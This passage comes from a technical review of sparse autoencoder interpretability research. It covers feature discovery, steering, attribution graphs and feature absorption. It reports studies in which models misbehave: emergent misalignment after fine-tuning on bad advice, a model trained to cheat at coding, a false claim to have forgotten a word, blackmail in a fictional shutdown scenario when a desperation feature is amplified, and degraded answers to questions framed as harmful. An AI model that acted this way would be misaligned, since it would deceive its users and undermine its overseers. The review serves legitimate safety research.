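The measured thresholds were slightly lower than this. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, and a concept that occurred once in 12 million tokens had roughly an even chance of having a feature. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features for the same chance, some 85 times as many. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must grow by the same factor. Compute depends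 on the product of dictionary size and training data, so it would rise about 7,000-fold.

Some new features in a larger dictionary divide a concept that a smaller one already covered, and others cover new concepts. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven that were more specific. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

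Templeton and colleagues thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found. They expected that finding all of them, in every layer, would take more compute than training the language model had. Many of the missing concepts may still be present in the reconstruction as combinations of other features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

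Prompting showed that the model had information about boroughs for which nobody could find a feature. Failing to find a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks that concept.

### Deception, flattery and insecure code

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries also contained features that seemed relevant to safety, including ones for insecure code, slurs, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The researchers found them mainly by writing prompts about a topic and looking for features that were active on all of them but not on contrasting prompts.

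Amplifying these features changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, much as amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model identify itself as the bridge. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the model normally corrected them politely. With the flattery feature amplified, it called the user an unmatched genius. Amplifying the insecure-code feature made the model write a program with a buffer overflow, a common security bug.

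Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, so a feature for deception does not by itself show that a model lies. A model needs some representation of deception to summarise a spy novel, and its training data includes many stories about betrayal and killer robots. When the researchers asked the model questions such as "How do you feel?", the active features included one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, but the model might use that feature to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. The researchers wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

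A feature can suggest what to investigate, as one case from Templeton and colleagues shows. They asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't erase a word from its own input. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they amplified it, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Anyone who knows how transformers work could have spotted the false claim from the text alone, but the researchers say they might not have predicted that a feature for internal conflict would be involved.

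### Whether a model recognises a name

When asked about an unfamiliar person or film, models sometimes invent facts and sometimes decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate unknown entities from known ones. They tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

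They then scored every feature at the last token of the name:

separation = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown entities. To avoid choosing a feature that works for only one type of entity, such as famous basketball players, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

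In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers found similar features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As a check, they tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" ones less often, though some of the titles may have appeared in the training data.

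Steering gave further evidence. Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The SAEs were trained on the base model, which Google had not yet trained to decline such questions, so the chat training probably used a signal that was already there.

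Asking the model directly was less informative, because Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "yes" even for unknown entities when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew them. But the researchers still depended on prompts to sort the entities into known and unknown, since the labels came from the model's own answers. The features add evidence that the model separates the two groups by the end of the name, before it starts to answer. They might track how familiar a name is rather than whether the model has stored facts about it, because the two usually occur together.

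Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that could predict mistakes. In a chat version of an earlier Gemma model, one feature's activation just before the answer correctly distinguished the wrong answer from the right one in about 73% of pairs, which is too low to rely on for catching errors. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

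### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from wrong advice about health, law and other everyday subjects. After fine-tuning on bad car-repair advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick money with ideas such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

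Prompts were enough to discover this behaviour, but not to explain the link between car repair and bank robbery. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

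They named the strongest one "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less so. Among the models they examined, the change in this feature separated the misaligned ones from the aligned without error.

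Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad car advice, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character, including its other habits.

Some prompt-level evidence supports the same hypothesis. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for wrong answers, the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in their chains of thought. A careful reader could have reached the hypothesis from these mentions without an SAE. With the SAE, the team could measure and change the persona, including in GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers.

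The measurement may also give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data in different proportions and got these results:

| Training data | Toxic persona feature clearly rises | Misalignment score rises above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% incorrect | 75% incorrect |
| Health advice | 5% incorrect | 25% incorrect |

The feature was also more active in a model they had trained to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Other tests found more deception in that model, so a wider set of prompts would also have revealed a problem.

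Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy case because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, another model could recognise it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came out in the top 100. But they needed the 44 test prompts to confirm which features affected behaviour.

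In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on open-weight models with better controls. They fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared each with a copy fine-tuned on sound advice in the same field, so that features for the field in general, such as medicine, would cancel out. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers in 17% to 35% of cases, while those trained on sound advice never gave more than one in 240.

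The researchers chose 126 of the features that had changed most because their descriptions suggested a link to misbehaviour. Steering with 25 of these made an aligned model misaligned while its answers remained mostly coherent. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature that is active on attempts to turn an assistant "uncensored" or "evil" raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning.

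Strong steering can disrupt a model in ways that look like misbehaviour, so Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, taken from the same pool of features that had changed most:

| Model | Average misalignment, selected features | Average misalignment, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

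The low averages in the first column show that most of the selected features had little effect. But choosing features by description clearly worked better than choosing them at random, and the size of the increase in a feature's activation didn't predict how well it steered. This is good evidence that the descriptions are at least partly accurate about what the features do.

The team then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features. They found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation, along with satire and mockery. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into questions and answers. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes produced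 a rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Both the themes and the form of the training data therefore matter. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these models were originally trained on, so the search can identify the kind of text involved but not the source of the features.

### Patterns in text datasets

An SAE can also describe text that a person or another model wrote. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran documents through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded the highest activation of each of about 65,000 features in each document. This gives a long list of the concepts in each document, and researchers can count how often each concept appears in different datasets.

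Researchers compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other leading models. They used SAE features to identify possible differences, then had a separate language model check each answer for them. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Because this work studies model outputs, it arguably belongs with prompt-level analysis, even though it uses an SAE to analyze them.

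The features can also reveal concepts that occur together unexpectedly. Jiang and colleagues used a standard measure of association:

association = log(P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))) / −log P(A and B)

The score is 0 if two features occur independently and 1 if they only occur together. The researchers kept pairs with high scores but largely unrelated names, which removed obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

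Researchers used sparse autoencoder features to study 10,000 examples from the published training data of Tulu 3, an open model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the responses, many of which contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to produce the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes for coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model, never produced the phrase. It came from a formatting instruction given to the model that had generated the data.

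Once someone knows the phrase, a text search will find every copy, and a few prompts will show whether the model has learned it. But nobody had a reason to search for it, and a language model used to look for odd correlations in the same data missed it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) presents discoveries like this as the main reason to use SAEs.

If each document comes with an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline, researchers can use the features to find possible reasons for it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how Movva and colleagues did this in 2025. An SAE turns each document into a list of feature strengths, and a statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then compares documents that strongly activate each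 selected feature with documents that don't activate it, and writes the difference as a hypothesis. These hypotheses describe correlations, so researchers would still need an experiment to establish a cause.

Other researchers have applied SAEs to human preferences. Developers use these preferences to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts features by whether their activity rises or falls with human approval. Those that rose included features for structured calculation and for ethical considerations such as privacy. *SparseRM* (2025) selects features that separate preferred from rejected answers. On questions that test truthfulness, four of the top ten features had names related to judging whether a statement is correct, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks". The paper concludes that the model has developed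 internal mechanisms for such judgments, but four names are weak evidence for that.

### Brains, proteins and genomes

Researchers have also used SAE features to interpret recordings of the human brain. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used brain scans of eight people who had listened to 200 sentences. They predicted how each small brain region responded to a sentence from the language-model features active on it and from how unexpected its words were. The method recovered earlier findings about regions that respond to difficult or abstract sentences. They then applied it to a group of regions that nobody had characterised before, and found that the group responded to content about people. Because the study used only 200 sentences, this finding is best seen as a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

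SAEs may be even more useful for models of proteins and DNA, because researchers can't ask these models questions in words. A researcher can edit a sequence and see how the model's predictions change, but needs some idea of which edit to try. Anthropic reviewed early work in this area in an informal update in July 2025.

In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on a small protein model. One feature was active on the Nudix box, a sequence pattern found in certain enzymes. It was also strongly active on a protein that had no label for the pattern in Swiss-Prot, a widely used protein database. Simon and Zou checked the protein's structure and other databases and confirmed that it contained the pattern. Those databases already recorded it, so the feature exposed a gap in Swiss-Prot rather than a new fact of biology. They found several similar cases, which show that when labels are incomplete,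 some of a feature's apparent mistakes will be correct.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues studied Evo 2, a model they trained on DNA from many species. One of its features was active on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. It was also active on CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store fragments of viral DNA, separated by short repeated sequences, as a record of past infections. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled the fragments but became inactive when they scrambled the repeats.

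Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model learned the functional relationship between viruses and bacterial immunity, not just a similarity between sequences. The experiment rules out the simplest explanation, that the feature recognises particular viral fragments. But the model could have learned that these repeats usually surround viral DNA without representing anything about immunity. The feature's activity elsewhere in the genome is easier to interpret. It was active in some regions with no viral label, where the researchers found genes typical of prophages.

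In a study of a larger protein model, Adams and colleagues found features that predicted how well hamster cells, which drug makers use to produce proteins, would express a given protein. Some of these features had no clear biological meaning. They may reflect a mechanism that biologists haven't described yet, but testing this would take laboratory experiments.

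## How changing a feature tests whether it causes behaviour

Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond reliably to something without playing any part in the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore test for an effect by changing the feature while the model runs.

### Two features for green

Anthropic published a simple example in May 2026. A prompt asked for the colour of grass in one word, and two transcoder features were active on the same token. Both responded most strongly to text about green in computer code, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

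The second feature mattered for a different question. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green (the code that web pages use for the colour), suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. They had guessed this from the later features it was connected to, using a measure of how strongly feature *i* usually affects feature *j*:

connection = vᵢⱼ × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

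Here vᵢⱼ is a fixed weight calculated from the decoder directions of feature *i* and the encoder weights of feature *j*, and the *a*s are the two features' activations. The averages bring the measure close to zero for features that are rarely active together, which removes many connections that the model never uses.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random rankings average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the strongest examples, barely better than chance, and 0.355 when also given the promoted words and the connections. The groups were meant to be confusing, so we can learn little about typical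 features from this test, but the strongest examples are clearly a poor way to choose between similar ones.

How strongly a feature is active isn't a good guide to how much it affects the model's prediction. Templeton and colleagues removed features from Claude 3 Sonnet on two prompts and measured the change in its prediction. The correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. An estimate that also accounted for how sensitive the prediction was to each feature had a correlation of 0.81 with that effect.

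Many features may have no measurable effect. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found this for most features in small models trained on artificial languages with known rules. In ordinary language models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gave each feature two scores. The first measured how well the words the feature promotes match the text that activates it, and the second measured how well those words match the feature's effect on generated text. Features that scored high on the second measure steered much better, while those that scored high on the first were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the intended concept.

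### Setting, removing and adding

An SAE splits an activation *x* into a constant, a sum of features and an error:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + e

As before, fᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and dᵢ is its direction. There are three common ways to change feature *j*:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Set its strength to *c* | x + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ |
| Remove it | x − fⱼdⱼ |
| Add α times its direction | x + αdⱼ |

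Removing a feature means setting its strength to zero. Researchers can also set a negative strength, which the encoder never produces, to push the activation in the opposite direction.

Setting a feature's strength and adding its direction have different effects when the strength varies between tokens. Suppose the strength is 3 on one token and 0 on the next. Setting it to 10 removes the variation, since both tokens then have a strength of 10. Adding 10 times the direction raises the strengths to 13 and 10, so the difference between them remains.

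All three formulas keep the error *e*, so whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in the activation. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from a company that builds interpretability tools, uses this approach for the same reason. Some researchers instead put the edited reconstruction back into the model without the error. The new activation is then

x − e + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

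This changes the model even if *c* equals the feature's original strength. The change could be large, as it was when researchers inserted an SAE's reconstruction into GPT-4. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by adding the feature's direction to the original activation.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and a bug in code

In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest activation in the SAE's training data. They did this at every token, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The researchers had named the feature from text that activated it, then predicted its effect in a conversation where it was normally inactive. The result supports the name better than more examples of text about the bridge would have.

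Raising and lowering the code-error feature both changed the model's output in ways that fit the feature's label. Setting the feature to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a program with no bug. Setting it to minus five times its maximum, on a program that did have a bug, made the model give the output the program would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly.

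The large values used in these experiments are a weakness. Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature beyond its natural range to get interesting results. They may have needed to do this because they changed one feature at a time, and related features are normally active together. At around 100 times the feature's natural maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

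Amplifying a feature shows that it can cause a behaviour, but not that it does so without intervention. To test that, researchers need to suppress the feature on a prompt where the behaviour already occurs. If the behaviour persists, the result is hard to interpret, because other features may be producing the behaviour instead. Goodfire found that strengthening one feature was normally enough to produce a behaviour in Llama-3-8B, while preventing a behaviour often required suppressing several features. This may be because later parts of a model can restore what an intervention removes.

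### Wrong answers to harmful questions

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that used suppression to explain a behaviour found through prompting. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions, each with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. They then added, before each question, a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

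This is a clean prompt-level result because the questions stayed the same and only the statement was new. But guessing would also score about 50%, so the accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model deliberately chose wrong answers, lost track of which answer was right, or failed in some other way.

The researchers first tested whether the statement changed which answer the model represented as correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that is active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. This feature was weaker with the harmful statement, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one, so the model usually still had the information it needed.

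Alternatively, the model might have selected the right answer as usual before a later layer reversed the choice. To test this, the researchers looked at attention heads that normally copy information from the correct answer. If a later layer were responsible, these heads should still have attended mainly to the right answer. But they gave the two answers similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one, so the problem began earlier.

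That left the possibility that something was interfering with attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and copies more information from tokens with higher scores. The score is a dot product of two lists of numbers, a "query" calculated from the current token's activation and a "key" calculated from the earlier token's. If both activations are sums of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

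score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ (strength of *i* at current token) × (strength of *j* at earlier token) × wᵢⱼ

The head's weights determine wᵢⱼ. The pair increases attention to the earlier token when wᵢⱼ is positive and reduces it when wᵢⱼ is negative.

On ordinary questions, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer interacts with the correct-answer feature to increase attention to the right answer. With the harmful statement, another feature became important at the current token. The researchers called it "refuse and redirect" because, in other text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It had almost no direct interaction with the correct-answer feature, but its interaction with features for harmful content was strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. This interaction reduced attention to tokens on which the harmful-content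 features were active. It would favour the wrong answer only if those features were more active on the right one, which is plausible because the right answer is the one the user could misuse.

The researchers tested the explanation by changing the features:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| Harmful statement added | 48.1% |
| Same, with "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
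| Same, with harm feature amplified on the wrong answer | 81% |

Suppressing the refusal feature only where it entered the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result as suppressing it everywhere. This is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention. General damage from steering is also unlikely to explain the result, since damage would not normally raise a model's accuracy from 48% to 93%.

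The evidence about the harm feature is weaker. Suppressing it on the right answer did not reliably restore accuracy, although the explanation suggests it should. The researchers think the model may combine signs of harm from many layers and features, so changing one has little effect. The reconstruction error also interacts with the refusal feature in ways they could not fully explain, so part of the mechanism may lie outside the features they studied.

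The origin of the behaviour is also unclear. The base model, before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly with the harmful statement included. Assistant training could have created the mechanism or extended an existing one. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. It found signs of similar mechanisms when users describe medical symptoms or ask for help with fraud, but studied these cases in less depth.

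### How attribution graphs work

The researchers in that study started with a few possible explanations and tested each one. Attribution graphs let researchers find candidate explanations without guessing them first. An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others, and which influenced the answer, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

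The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement using a transcoder with 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so easy predictions did not inflate the score.

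They then correct the copy for the one prompt they want to study. They run the original model, record the transcoder's errors and add them to the copy as fixed amounts. They also hold the attention patterns and the scaling of activations at their original values. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may still compute the output differently.

With these parts fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear:

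influence of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

For example, if a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Austin feature's input. The total input is the sum of the contributions from all earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the errors. The Austin feature is active if this total is above its threshold.

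Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers keep only the important ones. They ignore the signs of the connections and scale those entering each node to sum to 1. They then multiply the values along every path to the answer and add up the paths. If *A* is the table of scaled connections, the table of total influences is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct connections, the second covers paths with two steps, and so on. If half of the answer's input comes from the "Austin" feature, and 40% of that feature's input comes from Texas, then this path adds 0.2 to the influence of Texas. The standard settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500.

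Finally, the researchers group similar features by hand and test the graph by changing those groups in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but individual connections can be wrong.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

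*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" wouldn't show which it did, because the model could also have memorised a link between Oakland and Sacramento.

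The graph showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also had a more direct connection to "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the group that promotes the names of capitals. The model then named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals. These results fit the graph, in which the state and the request for a capital follow separate paths before they combine.

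A more convincing test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers made a second graph, for the Oakland prompt, and identified its California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this answer, so the model must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. The result doesn't show how much that step contributes to the normal answer compared with the memorised link. Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but needed stronger changes.

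### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. The Dallas example is one of these successes, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a new prompt.

One reason for failure is the transcoder's error. In the graph, each error appears as a node that influences later features but has no inputs, so nobody can trace where it came from. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. The graph shows that refusal features are active at the start of the answer, but because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, it doesn't show how the model recognised the request.

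The researchers measure this gap with two scores. The completeness score is the share of inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that they can trace all the way back to the prompt. In one graph, for a sentence ending in "telephone", the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. Most individual steps had an explanation, but almost 40% of the influence on the answer passed through an error.

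Fixing the attention patterns also hides why the model attends to particular parts of the prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features active on the text of option B, but did not show why the model had attended to that option. The harmful-question study also used multiple-choice questions, and its main finding was about attention, so a standard attribution graph would have missed it.

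The graphs also show only active features. If a model invents a fact because a feature for declining to answer was inactive, that feature won't appear. Researchers can compare the prompt with a similar one that activates the feature, but they need to think of the second prompt themselves.

Even a complete graph might describe the wrong mechanism. The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tested the method on a small logical model whose workings were known. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step calculations, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. If this also happens in large models, a missing intermediate step in a graph is weak evidence that the model skipped it. This would not undermine the Dallas result, because that graph contained an intermediate step, which the researchers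 confirmed by changing the original model.

Several groups have since reproduced many of the original findings, mostly in smaller models. In the groups' joint report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors say that errors are often so common that they block the important paths. They also warn that a graph records only one calculation. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but finding the model's general procedure for addition requires comparing many prompts.

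### Side effects

Steering can damage a model's other abilities, which matters both for controlling models and for testing causes. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the damage with 171 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that chooses a set of SAE features from a description of the desired behaviour, to steer two Llama models toward 14 styles. Another model rated how coherent the answers were, with 5 as the highest score:

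| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Coherence, unsteered | Coherence, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 64.1% | 46.3% | 4.57 | 2.24 |
| Llama 70B | 85.5% | 73.4% | 4.95 | 3.89 |

The damage depended heavily on the style. The smaller model still answered 60.8% of questions correctly when steered to be concise, but only 32.2% when steered to be funny, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Sprejer and colleagues tested only one steering strength. A weaker setting might have done less harm, but it would probably have changed the style less too.

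*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered models to ask particular types of question and varied the steering strength. Stronger steering generally produced more questions of the right type but reduced fluency and adherence to the required format. For some types, these problems began at lower strengths. The paper suggests this is because the models rarely ask those types of question on their own, so steering has to push them further from their normal behaviour. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) similarly suggests that strong steering reduces fluency because it may push activations outside their natural range.

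Benchmarks such as AxBench test whether steering controls models better than prompting does, but a causal experiment needs to compare steering with a control, such as the random features that Vetter and colleagues used. Experiments that suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, as researchers have done with Claude Sonnet 4.5, also need a control, because general damage to the model could cause some of the change in behaviour.

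### When the effect is real but the name is wrong

An experiment can show that a feature affects the output without showing that the feature's name is right. Anthropic's May 2026 update gives an example that matters for safety. The researchers placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which an assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds material it could use for blackmail. The model generally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers amplified several features that appeared to be about desperation, but only one made the model commit blackmail. That feature was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it.

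Anthropic concludes that the first feature causes behaviour motivated by desperation. The evidence fits this conclusion, but it would also fit if the feature made the model less likely to recognise the test. To separate these explanations, researchers could amplify the feature in situations where desperation should matter but the model has no reason to suspect a test. They could also check whether amplifying it affects whether the model recognises tests in situations unrelated to desperation.

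A feature's name can be wrong even in arithmetic, where researchers can check the feature on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, because it was often active before such sums in text. When they checked all pairs of numbers up to 99, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Suppressing the feature would disrupt the answer to 36 + 59 under either name. Only sums that end in 5 without adding 6 and 9, such as 32 + 43, can show which name is right.

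## Whether the features belong to the model or to the method

A feature can have an accurate name and affect the model's answer, yet belong to only one of several ways to divide up an activation. Adding enough of almost any direction will change a model's output, so steering alone can't show that the model uses that direction as a unit. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving a network "at its joints", but an SAE returns a list of features whether or not they match the network's own divisions.

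If SAEs recover the units a model uses, a large enough dictionary would be an inventory of the model, and the absence of a feature would be evidence that the model does not use it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that some researchers hoped to use such an inventory to check safety properties, such as that a model will never lie. If an SAE gives only one convenient description among many, its features may still help detect and steer behaviour, but researchers could not treat the dictionary as complete.

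### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces features from a smaller one instead of only adding to them. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as when the single San Francisco feature for Claude 3 Sonnet became eleven. This is fairly harmless in itself, since a detailed map also has more labels than a rough one, but there is no obvious point at which the splitting should stop. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which a "meta SAE" broke SAE features down into more specific ones, so a feature with a clear name may still be divisible.

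Absorption is more troublesome. A general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. In an example that Paulo and Belrose credit to Chanin and colleagues, a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the general feature may stay inactive.

Sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for the initial L and one for everything else about lions. An SAE can reproduce it with two features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. The lion feature can also reproduce it alone, by pointing halfway between the two directions at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has fewer active features and a smaller L1 penalty. The L feature then responds to "lemon" and "ladder"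 but not to "lion", an exception that its name doesn't indicate. Absorption may partly explain why Anthropic's brain science feature was inactive on some text about brains.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a case that shows both problems. In SAEs of different sizes, they looked for the feature that best detected inputs starting with "a". The table shows how many of the inputs with four two-letter beginnings that feature detected:

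| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" detected 78% to 89% of the inputs starting with those letters, and the general feature missed most of them. The general feature returned in the largest dictionary, as Peng and colleagues had predicted.

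### The same data with a different seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. If the model's activations determine the features, the two SAEs should learn the same features, apart from their numbering.

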